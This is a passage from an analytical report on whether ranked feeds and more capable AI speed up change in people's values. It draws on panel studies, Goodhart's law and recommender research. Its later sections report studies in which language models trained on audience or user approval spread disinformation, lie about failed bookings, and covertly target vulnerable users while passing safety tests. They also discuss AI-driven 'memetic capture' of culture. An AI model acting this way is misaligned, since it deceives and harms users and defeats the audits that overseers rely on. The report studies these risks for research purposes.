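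Comparing hourly hashtags with a survey of values over a decade exaggerates how much faster content changes. A fairer comparison would follow both over the same decade. Some of the apparent change in content would then cancel out, as when guitar rock loses popularity and regains it. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by measuring hashtags in the same way each year.

### How often adults change their minds for good

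In 1972, more than 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later, so few did that the long-running General Social Survey dropped the question. Either many people changed their minds, or people with the old opinion died and younger people with a different one replaced them.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested whether people more often update their opinions or hold settled opinions but answer inconsistently. They used 183 survey questions that the same people answered three times between 2006 and 2014. If people update their opinions, someone who changes an answer between the first and second interviews should usually give the new answer again in the third. If their opinions are settled and only their answers fluctuate, the third answer should match the first as often as it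 matches the second.

One question was whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If they had all been wavering temporarily, about 129 of them would have repeated the new answer in the third interview, and 147 did. So only about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, seem to have changed their minds lastingly. That share was below 1 percent for most questions and never above 5 percent. For 75 questions, Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change.

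The exceptions included all six questions about gay rights, which showed lasting change at a time when the issue was constantly in the news. Changes in party membership lasted better than changes in ideology, and people who started going to church tended to keep going. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that changes last when something external supports them, such as new friends at church. When Gauthier and colleagues switched on X's ranking for seven weeks, people followed new accounts, which might support changes in the same way.

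The method can't detect a change that moves everybody in the same direction by the same amount, which is what a feed with one bias for all its users might produce. Such a shift would show up in the survey's averages instead. The interviews also ended in 2014, before ranked video feeds reached most people. *Sexual prejudice declined across generational cohorts and genders* covers 2014 to 2024 and describes a more recent case of attitudes changing within generations as well as between them.

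*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that researchers found little lasting change partly because they followed people for only a few years, and that longer studies find change after major life events. This is a fair criticism of a study with three interviews, and it makes studies that track values for a decade or more especially useful.

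### Values over twelve years

Such studies are rare. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* found only two earlier ones that followed adults of all ages for long enough, one German and one Dutch. The Dutch one, *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022), analysed seven surveys of the same 1,599 people between 2008 and 2020. It sorted the answers into nine of Schwartz's values and compared how each person ranked them at the start and at the end. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings means that the order of a person's priorities didn't change.

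| Generation | People | Average age in 2008 | Correlation of priorities, 2008 and 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born 1925–1945 | 285 | 68 | 0.62 |
| Born 1946–1964 | 865 | 54 | 0.64 |
| Born 1965–1979 | 343 | 37 | 0.56 |
| Born 1980–1992 (Millennials) | 106 | 21 | 0.48 |

These figures probably make values look less stable than they are, because people answer questionnaires a little differently each time. For a single value, the average correlation across the whole sample was 0.53 between surveys one year apart and 0.44 between surveys twelve years apart. If hardly anyone's values changed in the first year, the one-year correlation falls short of 1 mostly because of noise, and dividing 0.44 by 0.53 gives a rough corrected estimate of twelve-year stability of about 0.83.

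The Millennials changed most, although the sample included only 106 of them. They came to care more about security, self-direction and other people's welfare, and less about excitement and social recognition. At the start they valued an exciting life much more than the oldest generation did, but about two-thirds of that gap closed within twelve years. The gap in hedonism didn't close. Each generation valued pleasure and comfort more than the one before it, and how much it valued them didn't change over time.

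The youngest people in the study were born in 1992 and had largely grown up before ranked feeds, so feeds can't explain why they cared more about pleasure than their grandparents' generation did. Leijen and colleagues suggest growing wealth and more attentive parenting as causes. Researchers who find new values among today's teenagers will have to rule out explanations like these before attributing the change to TikTok.

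Generational replacement changes a population's values slowly, even when the generations differ a lot. Suppose everyone is an adult from 18 to 78 and each year group is the same size, so one-sixtieth of adults are replaced each year. If 80 percent of the newcomers hold some value and only 20 percent of the people they replace did, the share of adults who hold it rises by one percentage point a year. Even if a feed completely changed the values of everyone who turned 18, it would affect only a sixth of adults in ten years.

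### Feeds and the years when values form

Selection among posts can therefore be very fast while selection among values is slow. Feeds could speed up selection among values mainly by influencing people while their values are still forming.

The evidence for such a period is good but not uniform. In Kiley and Vaisey's data, lasting change in general political views and in trust in other people disappeared after age 30. But only 22 questions showed a clear difference by age, and on eight of those, older people changed more. Many other opinions seemed settled before the survey's minimum age of 18, so the school years may matter most. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* reports that teenagers usually become more focused on themselves and on new experiences, and that this reverses in adulthood. Without a comparison group, researchers who followed teenagers with heavy feed use could easily mistake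 ordinary adolescent change for an effect of the feed.

Young people certainly get a lot from feeds. Wong (2026), in *How TikTok Shapes Young People’s Politics*, cites a 2024 survey in which 79 percent of Black Americans aged 18 to 26 used social media for news. Whether this changes what they care about is much less clear:

- Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave (2026), in *What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?*, ran a field experiment at a large American university. Watching political TikTok videos made students feel worse but didn't seem to change their political attitudes.
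- *Personal values clusters and their associations to social media behaviors* found links between medical students' values, their habits on social media and the ways they felt it had influenced them. But people with different values may simply use social media differently, and they may be wrong about what influenced them.
- Lan and Wang (2026), in *Cross-lagged analysis of the effect of adolescent loneliness on collective responsibility*, surveyed 403 pupils in Shanghai twice, a year apart. Lonelier pupils later cared less about collective responsibility and self-improvement. This suggests that teenagers' values respond to their circumstances, but the study was about loneliness and not feeds.

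None of these shows a feed changing anyone's values. A convincing test would change teenagers' feeds at random and then survey their values for years, which would be expensive and raise ethical problems.

Recent surveys of young people don't show them converging on one set of values. SINUS-Institut's *Between Nostalgia and New Horizons* describes a survey of 8,508 people aged 16 to 39 in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Spain in the summer of 2025. Most wanted profound social and ecological change, but a sizeable minority longed for a supposedly better past. Schena (2026) reports in *The younger generation prioritises health and stability over career and rebellion* that young people's values in Switzerland are becoming more diverse. This is some evidence that feeds don't push everyone toward the same values, though personalized feeds could push people in different directions. A single survey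 also can't separate the effects of age from those of generation.

Better data are coming from the European Values Study, which began its latest round of interviews in December 2025. The Policy Institute's *Major new project to investigate how values are shifting across Europe* (2026) announced funding for the British part. Even these data will come early, since someone who was 13 in 2018, about when TikTok took off in the West, won't turn 30 until 2035.

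### Why speed could matter in itself

Fast change could be dangerous even if it were no more likely to be bad than slow change, because people need time to notice harm. Suppose 100 people take up a diet that damages their health, and the damage takes two years to show. If the number of people on the diet doubles every year, it reaches 400 by then, compared with about 410,000 if it doubles every two months.

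The same speed can also limit the harm. If the diet goes out of fashion within a month, hardly anyone follows it long enough to get ill, and Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found that topics now fade faster as well as rise faster. The worst case is something that spreads quickly, does its damage slowly and is hard to give up. Most hashtags don't fit that description, but a value that people acquire at 15 and keep for life would. Adults' values change slowly, which protects them from feeds but would also make a mistake slow to undo.

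Fast turnover may also leave people less time to judge what they read. An article at ScienceNordic about the hashtag study gives a Danish example from December 2018. The day before parliament passed a finance bill that included a controversial centre on the island of Lindholm, the media took up a two-year-old dispute over a song about a young blond woman, and the bill got a rather subdued reception. But the dispute could have drawn attention away from the bill at any speed of turnover, so the example is better evidence of competition for attention than of harm from acceleration. In a statement published by the Bernstein Network, the researchers said their data show only a narrowing of collective attention, and that its effects on individuals still need study.

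Another worry is that people now learn from many strangers, and that what they learn is often new. In a review of Bentley and O'Brien's 2017 book *The Acceleration of Cultural Change*, Kootstra describes their view that cultural transmission used to be "thin and deep" and has become "shallow and broad". People heard folktales from a few elders, after many generations of retelling, whereas they watch videos from thousands of strangers, and a video may be only a day old. New content hasn't existed long enough to provide even rough evidence that it doesn't ruin the people who live by it.

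### Hanson's cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson has a broader theory, not dependent on feeds, of why fast change is dangerous. His essay *Humanity's Sports Car Has Broken Steering* compares culture to a car. A driver stays on the road only if they can see the turns and steer faster than the road turns. People can soon see whether a new way of fishing works, but the results of new norms about marriage, work or children take far longer to see.

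*Our Big Oops*, on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, argues that competition between whole cultures used to keep culture adaptive. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. They resisted change, and war, famine and disease often destroyed the ones whose norms worked badly. Since then, most have merged into a few hundred national cultures and then into one culture shared by the world's elites. Cultures now rarely die out, while activists change norms faster than ever for reasons that have little to do with survival. Hanson calls the result cultural drift and takes falling birth rates as its clearest sign.

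This is compatible with the panel studies, in which adults hardly change. Hanson means fast compared with the centuries that selection among cultures now needs, and a society can transform its norms in two or three generations without many adults changing their minds.

Selection among cultures can have weakened even though feeds select among billions of posts a day, because selection among posts happens inside a culture. Hanson makes a similar distinction, and thinks selection still works well on things that individuals can easily vary, such as technology and business practices. The Price equation can separate the two levels if z is the average quality of a culture's norms, w is the culture's growth and Δz is the change in z inside the culture. Suppose two equally large cultures score 6 and 4 for how well their norms help them survive, and changes inside each culture lower its score by 0.2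 per generation.

| | Better culture doubles, other stays the same size | Both grow equally |
|---|---|---|
| Selection among cultures | +0.33 | 0 |
| Change inside cultures | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Total change in average score | +0.13 | −0.20 |

The change within cultures is the same in both columns, and norms get worse in the second only because nothing offsets it. If feeds push norms in a bad direction, Hanson's theory explains why competition between cultures may no longer correct this. The theory gives no reason to think that feeds do so, and the −0.20 in the table is an assumption.

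Hanson's critics ask who the drift is bad for. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* points out that if the Amish, who have many children, eventually replace today's liberal societies, then selection among cultures is working as it should. Hanson expects something like this, since groups such as the Amish and the ultra-Orthodox Haredim have been doubling every 20 years. At that rate, a group of 300,000 would number almost ten billion in three centuries. Hanson worries that this future would lose innovation and liberal attitudes, but those are values of the present culture. The critic therefore thinks that evolution adds nothing to the simpler complaint that a culture we like may lose out to one we don't.

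Hanson replied that this is the worry, and that the evolutionary view helps people see the threat. Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to stop Christianity from replacing it. One commenter offered a stronger defence, arguing that a culture without selection loses abilities, just as a species without selection accumulates harmful mutations, and so gets worse at achieving whatever it values. Another doubted the forecast, since the Amish may become more liberal as their numbers grow and birth rates elsewhere may recover.

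The defence about lost abilities is the most useful here because it doesn't equate survival with goodness. Hanson's examples show how much the two can differ. The changes Hanson thinks may be maladaptive include more leisure, more democracy and less war. Hanson also says that reviving poverty, war and disease might restore selection among cultures, though the harm would obviously be severe.

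## Whether more capable AI curation would strengthen the selection

The sixth premise is that more capable AI would make feeds select more strongly for attention. AI could do this in four ways. Better models could predict more accurately what each person will engage with. Generative models could produce posts and videos, test many versions and keep the ones that do best. Assistants and companions could choose what people hear about through conversation rather than a feed. And AI systems could become part of the audience, so that some ideas spread because machines repeat them.

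### Better forecasts

The earlier calculation of the selected posts' goodness assumed that the platform already knows how engaging each post will be. In practice it has only a forecast, and the posts with the highest forecasts turn out less engaging than predicted. Their actual engagement exceeds the average by the selection intensity times the accuracy of the forecast, measured as the correlation between forecast and outcome. The table applies this to the top 1 percent of posts, assuming that forecasting errors are unrelated to goodness.

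| Variation in engagement that the model explains | Accuracy | Actual engagement of selected posts | Goodness if ρ = −0.2 | Goodness if ρ = +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.45 | 1.19 | −0.24 | +0.24 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 2.38 | −0.48 | +0.48 |
| 100% | 1 | 2.67 | −0.53 | +0.53 |

The first row is about the best published models achieve from a post's content alone. Platforms also know a lot about the user and probably do better. A model that explains four times as much of the variation doubles the effect on goodness, whether that effect is positive or negative, but even perfect forecasts can't make it larger than in the last row. If this were the only way AI could strengthen the selection, premise 6 would be true but not very alarming.

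X is again the best-documented case. In January 2026 it published a ranking system that uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the system ranks by learned predictions of engagement instead of features engineers designed by hand. *Phoenix* (2026), the documentation for its core, describes using transformers both to find candidate posts and to rank them.

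xAI's *x-algorithm* (2026), updated in May, calls the ranking model "Grok-based", but that doesn't necessarily mean the model understands a post the way a chatbot would. X's engineers took the architecture of the Grok-1 language model and gave it different inputs.

Learned ranking is also harder to inspect. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, points out that earlier code openly favored Elon Musk's posts. If the current system had a similar preference, it could be in the model's parameters, where people reading the code wouldn't find it.

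### Generated posts, assistants and AI readers

Generative models can supply far more candidates. If a feed chose its 15 posts from 15 million candidates instead of 1,500, it would show one in a million, and the selection intensity would rise from 2.67 to 4.95. With perfect forecasts and a correlation of −0.2, the average goodness of the selected posts would be −0.99, almost twice as bad as before.

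Repeated rounds of selection could matter more than the number of posts. If each new batch of posts imitates the most engaging posts from the last, the average post shifts every round, much as breeders get more milk from each generation of cows. Human creators already imitate successful posts, but a program can do it in minutes. Meta introduced Vibes, a feed of AI-generated short videos, in September 2025. Anyone with a chatbot can also write a hundred versions of a post for an ordinary feed.

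X's own software gives new posts a trial. Antipov reports that the August 2026 code includes bonuses for new authors and measures against monotonous feeds. By Mick's reading, new posts from accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers can appear around the 16th position in strangers' feeds. This helps unknown people find an audience, but it also gives someone with a text generator an easy way to test variants. X counters the crudest attempts by automatically applying a 30-day label to replies it considers "llm slop".

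An assistant selects more strictly than a feed, because someone who asks what happened today may get one answer instead of fifteen posts. SpaceXAI, which publishes X's ranking code, also publishes the prompts for its Grok chat assistant and for the bot that users can call into conversations on X. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to help choose the posts and ads they see. Conversations can reveal what people hope to do with an evening as well as what they tend to click on, so a company could use them to select posts by a better criterion or to appeal more effectively to people's weaknesses.

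AI already evaluates posts in a small way. On X, Grok labels some posts as fishing for replies, and according to Mick, the software checks for that label on the top 200 posts it could show a user. Creators who want to reach people must therefore also avoid that label. So far Grok works as a filter, and people still have to like or share a post before it spreads far.

### An objective that leaves things out

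*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines systems that optimize a proxy omitting some of the things people care about. In one example, a recommender has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Its total value is the sum of the four. To represent limited attention and screen space, the sum of their squares is capped at 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and quality.

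The table follows one possible path, with invented starting values and the assumption that no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Moderate optimization | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Strong optimization | 6.5 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| Maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

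Optimizing the proxy makes the platform better at first, because a feed that ignores revenue and quality wastes a lot of value. Anyone checking the results at the second stage would conclude that the proxy worked. The last small gain in the proxy, from 13 to 14.1, then reduces total value by four times the amount of that gain.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimizing an incomplete proxy converges, it always drives the omitted attributes to their minimum. They also show that if some omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes total value below any given level. The main condition is roughly that no attribute can be increased forever while total value stays above that level.

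Real platforms don't meet all these conditions. Users can leave when well-being falls, which gives the company some reason to care about it. Many posts are both engaging and good for the community, so more of one doesn't always mean less of the other. The theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes, whereas between August and early December 2026 X raised its penalty for dismissed posts four times. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates can make the system valuable again, even on pessimistic assumptions about how it behaves in between. But the person making the updates has to notice what is being lost and care about it. A company that adjusts its weights only to protect revenue is still optimizing an incomplete proxy.

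### How a good correlation can fail at the extreme

The tables with ρ are based on the assumption that engagement and goodness follow bell curves. If they do, a positive correlation means that stricter selection always gives better posts. But a few real posts may hold attention for reasons unrelated to the usual pattern.

Suppose that ordinary posts have a correlation of +0.2, as before, and that one post in a thousand is a fabricated scandal. The scandals have the same spread as ordinary posts but are on average 3 standard deviations more engaging and 2 standard deviations worse. Because they are so rare, the correlation across all posts falls only from 0.20 to 0.19.

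| Posts selected | Share that are scandals | Average goodness | Average goodness without scandals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1% | +0.33 | +0.35 |
| Top 1% | 7% | +0.35 | +0.53 |
| Top 0.1% | 40% | −0.39 | +0.67 |
| Top 0.01% | 92% | −1.78 | +0.79 |

A platform that measured the correlation would find it reassuringly positive. Showing users only the top 1 percent of posts would still leave them better off than a random feed would, but showing only the top 0.1 percent, with the same formula and the same posts, would leave them worse off.

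Mathematicians describe the general problem by writing the proxy as the true goal plus an error. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains why the effect of strong selection depends on the tails, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) On a bell curve, extremes are so rare that fewer than 1 percent of values more than 4 standard deviations above the mean also exceed 5. A very high score then most likely comes from a fairly good item with a fairly large error, so selecting harder still improves the goal. Heavy tails make a single enormous error much more likely. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, the highest scores come almost entirely from error, and the selected items end up no better than random ones.

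El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, calculated how selective a system can be before optimizing a proxy becomes counterproductive. They took a goal with a maximum value and an error that follows a power law, a standard heavy-tailed distribution. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, selecting fewer than about half of the items can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. But these figures depend on the goal having a maximum. When the goal also followed a power law, with a thinner tail than the error's, selection in one example became harmful only at about one item in four million.

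El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose user gradually comes to want whatever it has shown. They scored 100,000 versions of the recommender with a test that assumed the user's own taste was ten times as firm as it really was. Across the versions, test scores and the user's real satisfaction correlated at 0.8. The version with the highest test score gave the user a satisfaction of 986, while the best version gave 56,539. The simulation shows how a company could pick a very bad recommender using a test that is usually right, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't treat it as evidence about real platforms.

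These results mostly assume that the size of the error is unrelated to the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. When the goal and the error both follow bell curves, selection still improves the goal if the goal varies more than the error. In the paper's heavy-tailed example, where errors tend to be large when the goal is low, strong selection drives the goal to its minimum instead of back to average. Fabricated scandals fit this pattern, since they are gripping partly because they are false.

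Nobody seems to know how heavy the tails are for feeds. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) measured the reward models that companies use to train chatbots and found results consistent with light tails, which is encouraging, but those models don't rank posts. Views on TikTok probably do have heavy tails, judging by how many more views an account's most viewed video gets than its median one. X's score for a post can't have heavy tails, because it adds up probabilities that never exceed 1. However, the scandal example doesn't require heavy tails, only a small group of bad posts with unusually high scores. A platform could look for such a group by having people rate posts from the top 1 percent, the top 0.1 percent and so on.

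### Language models that compete for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training language models to win over an audience makes them less honest. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the social media task, a model wrote competing posts about the same news article, and 20 readers with different biographies, all simulated by GPT-4o-mini, each chose the post they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning posts. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the readers had thought. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

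The researchers tested the trained models on 1,024 new articles and used GPT-4o to check the posts for disinformation.

| | Untrained | Trained on winning posts | Also trained on readers' thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: posts with disinformation | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen: contests won against the untrained model | | 55.4% | 57.5% |
| Llama: posts with disinformation | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
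| Llama: contests won against the untrained model | | 52.8% | 52.4% |

The paper's summary reports that disinformation from Qwen increased by 188.6 percent for a 7.5 percent gain in engagement. The number of posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. Some of the errors were small. For example, one article reported that at least 78 people had died in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80. Even small errors like this are worrying in software that writes millions of posts.

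The summary leaves out that Llama became both more popular and more accurate. Both models ended with a rate of invented details near 5 percent, so perhaps these readers hardly noticed such details and neither rewarded nor punished them much. But the share of Llama's posts that encouraged harmful behaviour rose from 1.0 to 1.4 percent, and in a separate election task its campaign messages became slightly more populist and less accurate.

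The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. With these readers, disinformation on social media rose in only one of the four combinations of model and training method, and harmful encouragement fell slightly on average. Populism in campaign messages and misleading claims in sales pitches increased with both audiences, so those findings are more dependable.

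People judged only the sales pitches, and they preferred the trained Llama's to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. That gain is close to the one with simulated customers, so training on simulated people can produce text that real people prefer. But real readers might not reward false news posts, because they may know the facts or have seen other reports. El and Zou suggest that real feedback might reduce the problem.

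Companies can block some of this training. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election messages, the company's service rejected the job. It did not similarly restrict training for sales or social media engagement.

### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied assistants instead of posts. They trained a chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get thumbs-up ratings from simulated users in conversations such as seeking support with a personal problem, booking a trip or asking about politics. The chatbot had already had safety training, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. For example, it learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and gave a better rating.

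In the support conversations, the researchers then made only 2 percent of users "gameable", meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background and encouraged the harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It still did so when the descriptions no longer called the gameable users gullible.

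An audit that averages across users could easily miss a feed that treated 98 percent of people well and exploited the rest, because most of the measured effects would be close to zero. In the experiment, standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original chatbot and the one that targeted 2 percent of users.

Adding ordinary safety examples during training had little effect, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which could give a company false confidence. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

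The researchers simulated all the users and wrote in their weaknesses, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for harming them. It does show that a model can find a small vulnerable group without being told to look for one. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in larger models of another family. They expect better training methods to make the manipulation more effective, but their attempts to train over conversations of up to ten steps were too unstable to test that.

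A thumbs-up is closer to a stated preference than a click is, so the result also gives reason to doubt that simply asking users what they like would fix engagement ranking.

### Culture that no longer needs people

Kulveit and colleagues go much further, expecting AI to increasingly take over making, choosing and consuming culture because it is cheap, adapts to each person and offers endless patience and affection. People who refuse to use it may then be cut off from much of cultural life. Selection would increasingly favour ideas that AI systems process and pass on easily.

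Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. Other companies' models can now imitate the character after a few lines of prompting.

They also expect culture to change faster, because AI can generate and test variants without waiting for people. Conspiracy theories and extreme ideologies could become better at spreading before societies learn to resist them. In the milder outcome, human culture flourishes but loses influence, much as many Indigenous cultures in North America have gained new tools and audiences while remaining marginal in the states around them. In the worst outcome, machine culture becomes incomprehensible to people or treats them as a resource.

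Kulveit's essay *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* argues that harmful ideas could lose their natural limit. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. Hardly anyone believes the prophecy today, because the belief ruined the community that held it.

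Kulveit compares this to disease. A virus that kills its hosts too quickly spreads poorly, which limits how deadly it can become. But a virus that spreads mainly in one species and occasionally infects another has no such limit on how deadly it is to the second. In the same way, an idea that spreads mainly between AI systems could persist however much it harmed people. Kulveit thinks such an idea is more likely to persuade people to spend their resources spreading it than to cause mass self-destruction.

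One reader of the essay objected that most of the world's ideas don't need Xhosa minds to spread, yet those ideas haven't evolved to destroy the Xhosa, who now number more than nine million. Another added that a process with no need for people is indifferent to them rather than hostile.

This is a good reply to any claim that machine culture would seek to harm people. In the correlation example, losing the limit moves ρ towards zero, not below it. But zero could still be bad. Competition between communities used to weed out ruinous practices, and a process indifferent to human welfare would no longer do so. It might also waste land, money or attention that people need.

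Other readers found the mechanisms vague and asked for concrete cases. Kulveit's list includes people who come to believe that AIs are humanity's rightful successors and give them resources, people who retreat into machines that provide constant pleasure, and a culture that gradually restricts freedom in the name of preventing harm. These cases are clearer but still hypothetical. One commenter asked why the ideas that spread best among language models would be those that prompt people to help, rather than those the models happen to repeat.

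One commenter raised a different objection, that the harm may be ordinary waste. If AI systems are otherwise safe, elections continue and the law protects property, the remaining danger is that people spend their wealth badly, which they already do. The commenter thought the gap between typical and excellent uses of wealth matters far more than the extra losses to machine-made ideologies. Another commenter argued that people who kept their economic power could easily protect themselves from machine culture, unless AI became superhumanly persuasive. One reply was that wealth doesn't protect people from ideas, because culture helps determine their goals. Persuasion also doesn't have to be superhuman to move people, since the philosopher William MacAskill helped persuade many to give away money and change careers.

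One commenter objects that platforms already spread ideas whose believers needn't be sane or successful. If that hasn't brought civilization down, ideas spreading without human hosts may not either. The commenter put the chance of a truly catastrophic version at about 10 percent if people have trustworthy AI advisers to help them resist. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because people still do most of the liking and sharing that spreads posts on today's platforms. Kulveit's argument applies in full only when AI systems copy ideas mainly from one another.

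In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) names this kind of takeover and defines it as a process in which AI agents displace people from producing, choosing, passing on and arguing about culture, until culture no longer mainly serves people and they can't recognise what has happened. If people can't recognise it, a survey showing that they are content would not be evidence for or against memetic capture. Sahoo instead proposes measuring how much culture people still make, select and discuss with one another, and how diverse it remains. These measures would show how far AI had spread but not whether anyone was worse off. Sahoo also treats it as established that recommenders have radicalised politics and changed election results, which goes well beyond what the experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X found.

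### Capability in the service of a better criterion

The case against premise 6 uses the same equation as the case for it. Greater capability makes selection more effective, but it doesn't determine the criterion. A system that can predict what people will click on can probably also learn to predict what they would be glad to have seen. If it ranked by that prediction, every improvement in accuracy would make the feed better.

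Suppose goodness means what people endorse on reflection. If a system forecasts endorsement with an accuracy of 0.3, the top 1 percent of posts by that forecast are on average 0.80 standard deviations better than the average post. At an accuracy of 0.8, they are 2.13 standard deviations better. If ρ is −0.2, even a perfect engagement ranking lowers the goodness of the top 1 percent by only 0.53 standard deviations. On these numbers, a better criterion could raise goodness much more than better engagement prediction could lower it.

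More capable AI may also improve predictions of what users endorse more than of what they click. Platforms have billions of clicks to learn from but few considered judgements, so a model that predicts only clicks may already be close to its limit. A language model could read a post, consider what the user has said about their aims, and make a sensible guess from very few examples about whether they would endorse it. Researchers have already used language models to rate the anger in tweets and to find hostile political posts. X uses Grok, a more capable model, to correct a flaw in a cruder proxy by spotting posts that fish for replies.

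Users could also have their own AI advisers, working for them rather than the platform, that could filter a feed, point out manipulation or suggest stopping for the night. Some of Kulveit's critics rely on this defence.

Predicted endorsement is also a proxy, which weakens this case. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on users' approval, and it lied about bookings. A strong enough system could also win approval by changing what people approve of, like the one that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If creators use generative models to search for whatever the endorsement model rates most highly, they will find its largest errors. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* similarly argues that experts may judge ordinary proposals well but fail completely on one designed to manipulate them.

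A platform can guard against this by selecting less strictly, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several earlier works that propose limiting optimization for this reason. The platform can also keep checking its forecasts against what people say weeks later, and change the proxy when the two diverge. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results support that approach, as long as the checks cover what the proxy leaves out.

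Companies would also have to want to use the better criterion. Anthropologists and economists can debate whether users would eventually reward a platform for using it, but building a more accurate model won't settle that question. For example, by early December 2026 X had built its cut for "negativity" but hadn't switched it on.

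## Ranking by something other than engagement

Researchers have tested several other ranking criteria on real people's feeds. Some promote posts that express values the user has chosen. Others reduce the reach of the most extreme accounts, or promote posts that people on opposing sides both approve of. Software has to estimate any such criterion quickly for every post, so the criterion, like engagement, can be a poor proxy for what people care about.

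### Ranking by values the user chooses

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built a feed for X that ranks posts by Schwartz's 19 values. The language model GPT-4o reads each post, including its images and links, and rates how strongly it supports each value, from 0 (absent or contradicted) to 6. The user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1, and the software adds up the results:

score = sum over all 19 values of (user's weight × post's rating)

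This is X's formula with values in place of reactions. Suppose a user weights caring at 1, tradition at 0.5 and power at −1. A post about nursing a grandparent, rated 6 for caring and 2 for tradition, scores 7. A boast about firing people, rated 5 for power, scores −5. Predicted engagement still has some influence, because the posts come from the user's "For You" feed, which X has already filtered.

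Two experiments tested whether people could recognize a feed ranked by values. In the first, 141 people saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value that mattered to them according to a questionnaire. They identified the value-ranked feed 76.1 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. They did best with values such as caring (about 90 percent) and no better than chance with avoiding upsetting others. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognized their feed 72.6 percent of the time, compared with 61.5 percent for those who changed several. Each experiment was a single session, so neither shows whether people would keep using such a feed.

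In the second experiment, 47 of the participants could adjust all 19 sliders. Their settings matched their questionnaire answers moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.39. The order of posts in the feeds they made was almost unrelated to X's order (a rank correlation of 0.06), and the new feeds contained much more about caring and equality.

In these people's original X feeds, the strongest values were pleasure and novelty, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that engagement ranking favours individualistic values. But they didn't compare the feeds with unranked ones, and people may simply post a lot about having fun. The 2026 study that did compare X's feed with posts from followed accounts found that ranking mainly promoted tradition, conformity and security. Both findings could be true if posts about pleasure are common with or without ranking and X promotes rarer posts about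 rules and safety.

People often disagree about which values a post expresses. For *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 people rate the values in 5,211 posts. Two people's ratings of the same post had an average rank correlation of only 0.20, and GPT-4o agreed with people even less, at 0.17. (This measure can exaggerate disagreement, because most ratings are zero and one small change can reorder many values.) Training the model on posts that people agreed about raised its agreement with people to 0.29, and adjusting it to each person's answers on 25 test questions raised it to 0.33. For eight of the values, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in posts. Two users with the same settings may therefore disagree about whether a feed correctly ranks posts by a value such as security.

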